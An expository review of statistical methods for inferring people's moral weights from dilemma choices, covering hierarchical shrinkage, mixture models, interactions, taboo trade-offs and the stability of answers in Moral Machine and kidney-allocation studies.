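Eight dilemmas give eight differences in score. With 18 weights, there are at least ten independent ways to change the weights that leave all eight differences unchanged. If none of the eight dilemmas includes a doctor, for example, changing a respondent's weight on doctors has no effect on the differences. The respondent's answers give no direct information about these ten or more combinations of weights, so the posterior for them comes entirely from the group's mean and correlations. Eight noisy choices are also weak evidence about the other combinations, so an individual profile from this model is mostly the group's average with some adjustments.

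Other studies suggest how many answers are needed. Zilberstein and colleagues estimated only six weights per participant, using an algorithm that chose each question based on the earlier answers. The 26 participants still needed 40 comparisons on average, and one needed 74. The resulting weights predicted 75.8% of the participants' answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding questions that participants called too close to decide. Woerman's econometrics lecture slides, *Week 12*, cite a simulation by Train in which even 50 choices per person left a substantial gap between the estimated weights and the true ones.

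With so few answers, learning from the group does not always help either. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) used a survey in which each person made 16 choices between digital cameras, and predicted the last four from the earlier ones. When there were few choices to learn from, separate fits for each person predicted poorly, and a broad prior fixed in advance predicted best. A prior learned from the other respondents overtook it only at nine to twelve choices. In Kim and colleagues' test, by contrast, learning from the group did better with eight. The difference may be partly because the camera study learned its prior with a neural network.

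Individual profiles that mostly repeat the group are harmless for some purposes. The group's mean and spread are estimated from everyone's answers, so they can be quite accurate even when no single profile is. If the goal is to predict many people's choices, shrinkage reduces the average error, because most people are fairly close to the mean.

Estimating individual and group weights together can misrepresent someone who disagrees with the group. Suppose the group's average weight on sparing the young is 1.0, with a spread of 0.5, and Lars has a weight of −1.0 because he thinks the old deserve protection. Even if his eight answers alone point to exactly −1.0, with a standard error of 1.0, his combined estimate is (4 × 1.0 − 1 × 1.0) / 5 = 0.6, which wrongly indicates that he favours the young. He would have to answer more than 32 such dilemmas before the estimate became negative. This mistake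 would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. If one respondent in fifty is like Lars, getting every one of their age dilemmas wrong lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

Shrinkage can hide a whole minority in the same way. In Mette's group, where the mean is 0.8 and the spread is 0.5, about 5.5% of people have a negative weight. But if everyone gives eight answers, the shrunken estimates have a spread of only 0.22, and only about two people in ten thousand have a negative estimate. An analyst who wants to know how many people oppose a feature should calculate it from the group's distribution or from each person's full posterior, rather than by counting individual estimates. Any procedure that uses each person's estimated profile to vote on their behalf can undercount minorities in the same way.

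### A theory of how people learn each other's values

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) first proposed the model, in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, to explain how a child can work out what the people around them value after seeing only a few of their decisions. In their account, adults put weights on six kinds of relationship: to oneself, to kin, to one's own group, to all people, to individuals who return favours, and to members of a wider cooperative community. These weights determine how much a person counts someone else's welfare when making a decision. Each adult's weights come from a normal distribution centred on their group's norm, and the child infers the norm and the individual weights together.

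Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations with twenty agents in two groups. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and group. It quickly inferred the weights of its kin and the rest of its group but remained very uncertain about the other group. Kim and colleagues kept the individual and group levels but replaced relationships with features of road accidents. They also added correlations between weights, which the earlier model had left out for simplicity.

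The change of purpose affects how to read the estimates. A child can reasonably guess the values of a neighbour they hardly know by starting from the group's average. The theory that children guess this way would be right even if their guesses were often wrong. But researchers use such guesses in place of measurements, so they need the guesses to be accurate.

The simulations involved no human learners, but Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people make these inferences. In their experiments, one player chose between two ways of splitting points with another, and participants predicted that player's choices over many rounds. The payoffs were random, so that generosity, selfishness, envy and guilt would often favour different options. A Bayesian model in which people start from a view of the population and update it after each choice matched the participants'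 predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types, such as selfish or generous.

The experiment supports the idea that people infer graded weights from choices, but it had no groups with different norms, and dividing points is quite different from deciding who dies. It also shows that people's priors can be partly wrong. Participants correctly expected others to be mainly self-interested, but they also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the players' choices showed the reverse. A newcomer with this prior would make the same error about a stranger until they had seen enough of the stranger's choices to correct it.

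### How much individual models gain

How much accuracy an analyst loses by pooling depends on how people differ. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) compared separate models for each person with a single model for everyone, using kidney-allocation dilemmas. Their two datasets had 30 and 80 participants, and they kept only people with at least 300 answers, so shrinkage was hardly needed. They tried three machine-learning methods on each dataset. Individual models were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and the group model was more accurate in the sixth, 90.9% against 89.9%. They conclude that individual models consistently did better, which slightly overstates these results.

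The comparison may also understate the benefit of individual models. The features for the first dataset include the participant's city, state and time zone. With only 30 participants, a flexible group model could use these features to distinguish particular people and fit their individual patterns of choice, which would make it partly an individual model.

The average gain can be small even when some people disagree widely. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each participant in one of their kidney studies, two participants' models agreed on 75% of possible cases on average. The most similar pair agreed on 95% and the least similar on 52%, little better than chance. One shared set of weights would be badly wrong about at least one person in the least similar pair.

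Shrinking individuals' weights toward the group average is riskier when people's weights differ in direction than when they differ only in size. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted separate weights for each person in four datasets. People differed mostly in the size of their weights in the kidney and food-distribution data, but in direction in the Moral Machine data and in a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Differences in size can arise because some people answer more consistently than others, and a pooled model still gets the sign right for nearly everyone. Shrinkage is therefore fairly safe for the kidney data but riskier for the Moral Machine data, for which Kim and colleagues built their model.

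### Who belongs to the group

The analyst has to assign people to groups before fitting the model. Kim and colleagues write that a group can be a country, a culture or a region. The Moral Machine infers location from where a person connects, so a Dane who plays on holiday in Japan counts as a respondent in Japan. If the average weight there is −0.4 instead of 0.8, with the same spread, the same answers from Mette would give an estimate of 0.08 instead of 1.04.

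For the prediction test, Kim and colleagues treated each sample of users, from anywhere in the world, as a single group. The gain over separate fits therefore shows that knowing what Moral Machine users in general think helps predict an individual's choices. It doesn't show whether grouping users by country would help further. Testing that would require comparing one worldwide group with many national ones.

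Smaller groups fit their members better but provide less data. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, a model of judgments about humanitarian aid, cites practitioners' advice to have around 200 respondents in each subgroup, twice as many as in the Danish sample. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention adding a third level, in which group norms vary around a universal norm, so that estimates for small groups also draw on data from other groups. Another option, which Stan describes, is to predict the average weights from several characteristics at once. An analyst could then use the age, religion and country of a 70-year-old Catholic in Copenhagen together, rather than assigning that person to a single group. The analyst must still choose the characteristics, and the estimated weights of a person who disagrees with similar people are still pulled towards theirs.

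The term "group norm" can also mislead. In ordinary speech a norm is a standard that people think they should follow, but w_g is only an average, and perhaps no member of the group would endorse it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences are facts about people, and that a designer may not be able to learn what a machine ought to do by combining them, whatever the method. It also objects that Kim and colleagues assume people decide as utilitarians, but this objection is weaker because a weight on crossing legally can represent respect for a rule as well as concern for consequences.

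### When opinion is split

The normal distribution has a single peak. Most people are near the average, and the further a view is from the average, the fewer people hold it. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025), which uses the same kind of prior for shoppers, describes it as a model of "unimodal preference heterogeneity". Moral opinions aren't always distributed this way.

Suppose 55% of a group have weights close to 1.5 on some feature and 45% have weights close to −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each camp. A bell curve fitted to the whole group has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1.52. It places about a quarter of the group between −0.5 and 0.5, where people hardly care about the feature, although almost nobody has weights in that range. A policymaker who saw only the curve might look for a compromise in the middle that satisfies neither camp.

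Assuming the wrong shape also distorts the estimates for individuals. If a person's own answers give an estimate of 1.5, with a standard error of 1.0, the model with a single curve changes it to 1.09. A model with two camps would give 1.46, because someone with those answers almost certainly belongs to the first camp, whose other members all have weights close to 1.5.

A mixture model estimates several types of people, each with its own weights, and the probability that each person belongs to each type. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applied one to choices between AI systems with different ethical properties, such as privacy. Four types fitted the choices better than a single average set of weights, or three or five types. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), a mixture model divided 108 people playing an economic game into two types. About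 55% disliked ending up ahead of the other player and put a modest weight on doing what would be right if everybody did it. The other 45% put more than twice as much weight on that principle and showed no clear dislike of being ahead.

Such types may not be real camps, because a mixture model can also divide a smooth range of views into several types. Another reason for caution is that the results of the economic game differed when the researchers presented it as a market to 112 other people. The shares became 64% and 36%, and this time the type that disliked being ahead put more weight on the moral principle than the other type did.

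Nowak is preparing a study that will compare the two approaches directly. Participants in six languages will answer 27 dilemmas about who should receive aid first. Nowak worries that a single set of weights fitted to many cultures might not match the views of any of them, so AllotNet combines eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria, in proportions that depend on each participant's background. The registered plan is to compare it with a hierarchical Bayesian model.

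So far Nowak has tested AllotNet only on simulated people, whose hidden types Nowak fixed in advance. AllotNet recovered the overall ranking of the criteria perfectly. It sorted people into their types less well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though it had 98 million choices to learn from. The real study will yield only several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample. With so few, the simpler hierarchical model may well predict better, even if opinion really is split.

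## How considerations combine in a judgment

Hierarchical and mixture models let people have different weights, but they still assume that each person adds up the weighted features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a feature and each w is the feature's weight. The formula assumes that a feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are, that each extra unit of it counts as much as the last, and that enough of one feature can make up for any shortfall in another. Strictly speaking, only the first is additivity, but people can violate all three.

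Suppose Clara counts years of life only if neither patient has dependants. Ten extra years will decide some of her choices and not affect others, so no single weight on years describes her choices. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

David cares whether a patient has any dependants, but not how many. A weighted sum that uses the number of dependants can't represent this threshold. If the analyst recodes the number as a yes or a no, a weighted sum can describe David's judgments perfectly.

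Elif gives dependants strict priority and looks at years only to break ties. No number of years makes up for a dependant, so she has no exchange rate between the two. If the survey's patients never differ by more than 10 years, a weighted sum that counts each dependant as 11 years can still match her choices. But the same weights would give the kidney to a patient with 12 more years and one fewer dependant, which Elif would never do.

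If considerations add up, one more dependant changes the difference between two patients' scores by the same amount regardless of which patient is ahead. This difference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one patient over the other. The percentages change less when one patient is already far ahead, so they can't show on their own whether considerations add up.

### Using a neural network to find missing principles

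The Moral Machine's characters and circumstances have more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions alone, too many to check one by one. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed using a neural network to identify which interactions to examine in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), and developed the method further in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). They used only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

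They first fitted a simple choice model to about 80% of the data and kept the rest for testing. The model had a weight for each of the twenty characters, a penalty for groups that the car could save only by swerving, and a penalty for groups crossing illegally. They then trained a neural network on the same choices. The network received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way. Next, they listed the dilemmas in which the two models' predictions differed most and looked for what those dilemmas had in common. They added that to the simple model as a new feature, refitted it and compared it with the network again. They repeated this until the two models predicted about equally well.

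One of the largest differences between the two models' predictions was for a dilemma with a pregnant woman crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat crossing legally in the other lane. Respondents saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature for dilemmas with humans on one side and animals on the other. After finding another cluster of errors, they added a feature for dilemmas with young people on one side and old people on the other. They also added features for number, sex, fitness and social status, the other four contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas.

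These features are complicated interactions, although they look simple. To detect that a dilemma sets humans against animals, a model has to check all twenty kinds of character on both sides.

In later rounds, Agrawal and colleagues added contrasts such as doctors or pregnant women versus other people, and divided age into children, adults and old people. They then let each contrast depend on who was crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. They also needed a separate feature for criminals versus animals, because respondents' strong preference for humans over animals did not extend to criminals.

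It may seem odd to compare the simple model with another model instead of with people's actual answers. The reason is noise. Let f be the true share of people who would choose an option, g the simple model's prediction, and y the share observed in the data, which has noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between the data and the simple model is then

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to find cases where f and g differ, but with millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly come from noise. If h is the network's prediction, the gap between the two models is

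E(h − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E(f − g)(h − f) + E(h − f)²

The last two terms shrink as the network gets closer to the truth. Once they add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide than the data. In the first study, the network began to outperform the simple models at around 100,000 judgments.

Starting with the simple model's largest errors on the raw data can mislead a researcher, because the largest one probably comes from a faulty record. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, whereas between 11% and 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance alone could hardly produce such a result among 649 people. Someone may have submitted the same answer hundreds of times.

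The second study used 15.2 million decisions and tested each model on dilemmas that it had not seen:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters, swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

In the first study, the six contrasts raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, against 77.4% for the network.

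In the second study, adding all the interactions raised predictive accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while the two additive penalties for swerving and illegal crossing had raised it by 3.7. There wasn't much more to gain, since even predicting the most common answer to every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time. Additivity is a good approximation across the dataset as a whole, but a very poor one for dilemmas in which the car must hit either people crossing illegally or a pet.

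Interactions also make the weights harder to interpret. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.34 and a dog 0.33, even though respondents value men more than dogs. The feature for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.03, now accounts for most of the difference. Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable, but it has about 200 weights, and many of them mean little on their own.

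The interactions may not exist in any individual's mind either, because the model has one set of weights for everybody. Suppose half of a population cares only about saving humans over pets, with a weight of 4, and the other half cares only about saving those who cross legally, also with a weight of 4. When only one of these considerations is at stake, 74% of the group's choices favor it. If the two effects simply added, 89% of choices would save a human crossing legally over a pet crossing illegally, but the actual figure would be 98%. The considerations therefore seem to interact in the group's choices, even though everyone in it follows a simple weighted sum.

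Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions and then ran new experiments with about 2,000 people to test three of the patterns they had found. The best test of additivity is to add the same person to both sides, which can't change the difference between the two sums. In the Moral Machine data, 66% of respondents saved a girl crossing illegally in the car's path over an old woman. With an adult woman added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. When the girl was crossing legally, 89% saved her side without the added women and 87% with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the rules, but not when an adult is with them.

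The result depends partly on how the analyst codes illegal crossing. If the model counts the people who cross illegally, as Kim and colleagues' model does, the extra woman adds an extra penalty, and a plain sum predicts the fall from 66% to 53%. But the same sum also predicts that adding a woman to each side should help the girl when the old woman is crossing illegally, and adding the women didn't help her. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. The published table shows them in the opposite direction from the text, apparently because two column headings are swapped.

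The other two experiments are weaker evidence against additivity. In one, participants chose whether to save a person or a dog, and they saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than other people. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, but an additive model with a low weight on criminals would predict the same result.

The last experiment compared crossings without a signal to the average of legal and illegal crossings. When the car was heading for a man and the alternative was a woman, 14% of participants saved him if there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% for legal and illegal crossings. Agrawal and colleagues think people don't give the benefit of the doubt to those they value less. Some of this gap would appear even if people simply added up the considerations, because the logistic curve that converts scores to probabilities is not straight.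 If crossing legally adds 1.1 to the man's score and crossing illegally subtracts 1.1, the average is 19% even if nobody treats the missing signal as suspicious.

### Editing features before comparing totals

A model of one person's choices avoids the problem of mistaking disagreement for interaction. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed one that can represent thresholds and some interactions while remaining readable. They derive it from five axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

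- **Complementarity:** the order in which the options appear makes no difference, so the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to one.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probabilities for A against B and for B against C are enough to work out the probability for A against C.
- **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability between zero and one, there is some rival against which the person would choose the option with that probability. This is a technical condition that rules out gaps.
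- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds for most features, but a few "context" features may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a score and that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores, through some S-shaped curve. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum with one term per feature, though the terms needn't be linear. If we also assume that the terms are linear and the curve is logistic, we get the ordinary utility model. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth allows interactions with the context features.

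Cousins and colleagues consider the first three axioms desirable in a decision process, and the last two true of only some people. People sometimes violate the first three too. Strict priority also fits only approximately, because Elif is completely certain that the patient with more dependants should win, and the proof shows that weak transitivity rules out complete certainty.

The resulting model has two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, reducing it to a yes or a no, or giving each extra unit less weight. In the second, the person combines the edited values and compares the two patients. For David, the editing stage might turn zero, one and two dependants into 0, 0.6 and 0.6 points, which he then adds to the points for other features. The software learns these points from a person's choices, requiring only that they never change direction as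 a feature increases. If one dependant raises a patient's score, a second can't lower it. The software can also learn a different set of points for each value of one context feature.

Cousins and colleagues tried this on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected in two studies, with 15 and 40 participants. They fitted the model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy was 0.90 in both studies. Logistic regression, the ordinary weighted sum with the logistic choice rule, scored 0.90 and 0.89. Decision trees, which can easily represent thresholds and interactions, did worse, at 0.83 and 0.79.

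For participant P4, the two-stage model had an accuracy of 0.78 and logistic regression had 0.76. Both models showed that P4 cared most about dependants and alcohol, and hardly at all about past crimes. The two-stage model also showed that having one dependant instead of none mattered much more to P4 than having two instead of one, and that the years a patient would gain mattered only if that patient had no dependants. A hospital that used the logistic regression weights would misrepresent P4's views on a patient with five dependants, whom P4 would probably treat much like a patient with one.

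The profile is plausible, but nobody asked P4 whether it was right. The 0.02 difference in accuracy is too small to show whether it is, since both figures varied by more than that between random divisions of the data. P4 is also harder to predict than most participants, so even the richer model leaves out a good deal. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust these models.

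Such different models can predict equally well because they disagree about few pairs. The patients in P4's study had zero, one or two dependants, which gives nine possible combinations for a pair. A person with a threshold at one dependant and a person who counts dependants disagree about which patient has the advantage only in the two combinations where one patient has one dependant and the other has two. Even then, the other features often decide the choice. To distinguish the two people, a survey would need many pairs with one dependant against two and little else to choose between them, and random pairs include few of these.

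Cousins and colleagues also simulated five people with known decision rules. One gave a patient one point each for having more years to gain than the other patient, having any dependants, and having waited more than six years, with some random noise. Logistic regression predicted this person's choices correctly 74% of the time, even though it assumed the wrong rule, and the two-stage model did so 76% of the time. Across all five, some of whom used strict priority, the averages were 85% and 89%. Interviews with real people suggest that rules of this kind are common. The fact that a weighted sum predicts someone's choices well is therefore weak evidence that the person decides by adding up considerations.

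### Why weighted sums do so well

The same results also support using weighted sums. If a model with the wrong rule loses only a few points of accuracy, an analyst who wants predictions may not need the right one. Most considerations in these dilemmas consistently count in one direction. For example, having more years to gain rarely counts against a patient. A sum that gets the direction and rough size of each consideration's effect right will therefore usually choose the same option as a more complicated rule. Cousins and colleagues cite a long line of research where simple models predicted people's responses well, including Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

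Models that add considerations together also need little data. In both studies by Agrawal and colleagues, the simple choice models did well with as few judgments as a laboratory experiment collects, while the neural network did poorly. Most moral surveys are much closer in size to a laboratory experiment than to the Moral Machine. With a few dozen answers per person, a model that allows many interactions can easily fit noise that looks like a moral principle.

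Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, that people weigh moral considerations against each other. They tested this with a dilemma about war. A country that is certain to win can end the war sooner by bombing civilians, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them. The country can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The 1,745 participants judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged them again after a change in whether the civilians supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

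Most participants (71%) chose a compromise between sparing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers at least once, and most of these people did so repeatedly. This conflicts with an earlier suggestion by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that the prohibition on harming bystanders is "nonnegotiable", so that people can't weigh it against saving more lives. About a fifth of all participants gave the same extreme answer every time, as they would if one consideration took strict priority over the other.

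The compromises were also consistent. Guzmán and colleagues counted the contradictions in each participant's choices, meaning cases where the choices implied, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one outcome was both better and not better than another. Someone answering at random would typically produce 61 contradictions. In the version where neither group was willing, 59% of those who compromised produced none. Greene replied that the theory does allow compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer that the theory still can't explain why they are so consistent.

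This is good evidence for weighing, but it counts against a plain weighted sum. If people multiplied civilian and military lives by two weights and added the results, the best choice would always be at one end of the range, except in a tie. In the version above, weights of 0.61 on a civilian and 0.39 on a soldier give 2.44 points for sparing all 4 million civilians and 2.34 for saving all 6 million soldiers. Every compromise scores between these two totals, so nobody who chose by this sum would compromise.

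The formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers is close to

score = √0.61 × √civilians + √0.39 × √soldiers

when neither group was willing. The square roots mean that each further life saved in a group adds less to the score than the one before. The best choice is then to spare about 2.0 million civilians and save about 2.9 million soldiers. The score is still a sum with one term for each group, so it is additive in the strict sense, but it isn't linear.

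The weights also depended on the circumstances. The weight on civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. This is an interaction, because willingness changes how much a life counts. An analyst could fit a separate weight for each circumstance, but would first have to know that willingness mattered.

### Taboo trade-offs

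Some people are prepared to trade one consideration for another but dislike doing it. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo if it gives up something people hold sacred, such as human life, for something ordinary, such as money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added this reluctance to a utility model:

score = weighted sum of the features + τ × I

The indicator I equals 1 if the option makes a sacred feature worse and an ordinary one better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. It doesn't apply to the reverse trade, since paying money to save lives breaks no taboo. A large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty, which couldn't happen if sacred features had strict priority.

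Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters about 16 transport plans. Each plan would raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Nine of the plans involved a taboo trade-off. The estimated penalty for such a trade-off was −0.44, a little less than the effect of 20 more minutes of travel, but its standard error was 0.23, so it was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. Including the penalty hardly changed the model's fit. When the model left it out, the estimated weights on injuries and deaths were 10% to 15% larger, because they also included people's dislike of the trade itself.

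The distortion was much larger in a later study of Dutch health policy. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked 708 people to choose between insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die for lack of coverage. Under a plain weighted-sum model, the average respondent would pay 1.98 euros a month to save 1,000 lives. When the model included taboo penalties, that estimate fell to 0.57 euros, but respondents would also pay about 20 euros a month to avoid any policy that lowered premiums but let more patients die.

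To avoid a cut in premiums that would cause 5,000 deaths, respondents would pay about 10 euros a month according to the plain sum and 23 euros according to the model with penalties. If the cut would cause 50,000 deaths, the estimates are 99 and 49 euros. A government that relied on the plain sum would underestimate opposition to small losses of life and overestimate opposition to large ones.

The penalties improved the fit significantly, although both models explain only a small part of people's choices. The aversion also varied between people. When Smeele and colleagues divided respondents into three groups, all three disliked lowering premiums at the cost of lives, but only two also disliked policies that raised premiums less than the alternative while letting more patients die.

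A fixed penalty doesn't prove that people feel they are breaking a taboo. Someone who always picks the policy with fewer deaths, without looking at how many fewer, would also seem to have a large penalty and a small weight on each life.

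## Whether people have stable weights

All these models, whether they add considerations up or let them interact, assume that a person has some fixed way of judging that the analyst can find. Most surveys can't test this because each person answers only once. In two projects on kidney allocation, researchers tested it by asking the same people the same questions again over several days.

### Asking the same question again

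Boerstler and colleagues invited people to take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed data only from those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Six of the sixty dilemmas in each session were the same every time. To make these harder to recognise, they swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features.

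Response stability, or how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated dilemma, was about 99% or higher for the dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed. For the four that divided participants, it averaged 86% to 90%, so people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this range as 10% to 18%. Some participants answered the hard dilemmas the same way every time, and others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to any repeated dilemma.

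These figures indicate less stability than they appear to. A person's usual answer is whichever one they give more often, so stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered the same dilemma twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. A person with a stability of 86% will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time, and a survey that asks them once has a one in seven chance of recording their less common answer.

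Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. The repeated dilemmas ranged from easy ones, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to hard ones, where the features split four against four. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the dilemma involved more trade-offs. The figure for the public may be higher, because most of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more conscientious.

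### What the logistic rule already predicts

A defender of utility models can reply that these models predict changed answers on close calls, even from a person whose weights never change. Ruth, for example, has a probability of 0.60 of choosing the patient with 20 years to gain over the one with 10 years and two dependants. If she sees this pair twice, she has a 48% chance of giving different answers, even if her weights stay the same. Under the rule, a stability of 86% corresponds to a lead of about 1.8 points, and a stability of 99% to a lead of about 4.6.

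Much of the evidence supports this reply. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that answers to the hard dilemmas were more stable the further apart the patients' scores were, with a correlation of 0.43. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in all six of their repeated dilemmas. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients differed on five features in one easy dilemma and all three hard ones, but stability was 99% for the easy one and 86% to 88% for the hard ones. Haste doesn't explain the instability either, because unusual answers to the hard dilemmas took longer than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one dilemma.

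However, the rule doesn't fit the details very well. When two patients have equal scores, it predicts an even split, which would give a measured stability of about 59%. The line that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to their data gives 86% for such pairs. A straight line may overstate the figure, and some apparent ties aren't real because the estimated weights contain errors. But many people seem to have steady reasons for preferring one of two patients whom the model scores equally. If so, some of what the model treats as randomness comes from considerations that its features leave out.

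Close calls reveal the most about a person's exchange rates, because they show where the person's choice switches from one patient to the other. But people answer them least reliably, so an analyst who wants precise weights has to present each one several times.

If a person's weights are fixed and only the noise varies, their answers should be as consistent between sessions ten days apart as between sessions one day apart. To test this, researchers have to compare whole sessions instead of single answers.

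### Comparing models from different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in the larger study. They then counted how often the models from two of a person's sessions agreed, which is a measure of model stability. They did this with logistic regression and with random forests, which combine many decision trees:

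| Models compared | Study with 19 people | Study with 52 people |
|---|---|---|
| One person's sessions | 81–85% | 80–83% |
| Sessions of a perfectly consistent simulated chooser | 88–90% | 89% |
| Different people | 75–80% | 73–78% |

The simulated chooser followed a strict order of priorities. In the larger study, it gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer, then used elderly dependants to break ties, then years of life, and so on. Although it always applied this order, the models fitted to its answers in different sessions disagreed on about 11% of pairs, because sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely and each session had mostly different dilemmas. For real people, the disagreement between sessions was 17% to 20%, and more than half of it would occur even if they were perfectly consistent.

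Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But their simulated chooser also had no noise in its answers, and noisy answers would make the models differ more even if the weights stayed the same. A better baseline for this purpose would be a simulated chooser with fixed weights that changed its answers on close calls as often as real people do. If its sessions agreed about 83% of the time, changing weights would not be needed to explain the gap.

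They also find it surprising that people agree with themselves only about 5 to 7 percentage points more than they agree with others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, at least 300 answers, while the models of a single person's sessions used about 60 answers each. Having less data would make the single-session models differ more even if the person's views were completely steady.

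Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence of change because they examined the time between sessions. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the rank correlation between time apart and agreement was −0.12). Fixed weights with random noise wouldn't produce this decline, so some people did change how they decide. But the time between sessions explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in agreement.

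They then divided participants into four types, depending on whether they were above or below the median in response stability and in model stability:

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
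| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and often changed their importance |

Splitting people at the median puts about half of them in the unstable group however stable the population is, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. The evidence that the last group kept changing the importance they gave to features is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report that a measure of this group's changes rises steeply across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure is a running total of changes, so it can't fall, and noisy answers alone would make it rise.

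Prediction was much harder for the last group than for the first. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher when the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers. It was 5 points higher when they trained a single small language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers, although GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks for all four groups. Neither gap shows that these people's values were changing, since random answers would also be hard to predict. Models trained on one session usually became worse at predicting this group's answers as more questions went by, which is better evidence of change. Drift therefore explains part of the difficulty, though it added only a few percentage points to the error rate.

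### Noise, fatigue, learning and moral change

People might change their answers for at least four reasons, and each would leave a different pattern in an ideal set of data. Each also gives the analyst a different reason to trust some answers more than others:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Answers to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reversals are as common between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones | All of them, averaged |
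| Fatigue | People use fewer features as they tire and more after a rest | Early or rested ones |
| Learning one's own mind | Answers change a lot at first and then settle | Late ones |
| Moral change | Answers are steady, shift, and are steady again | Usually the latest, if the person had good reasons to change |

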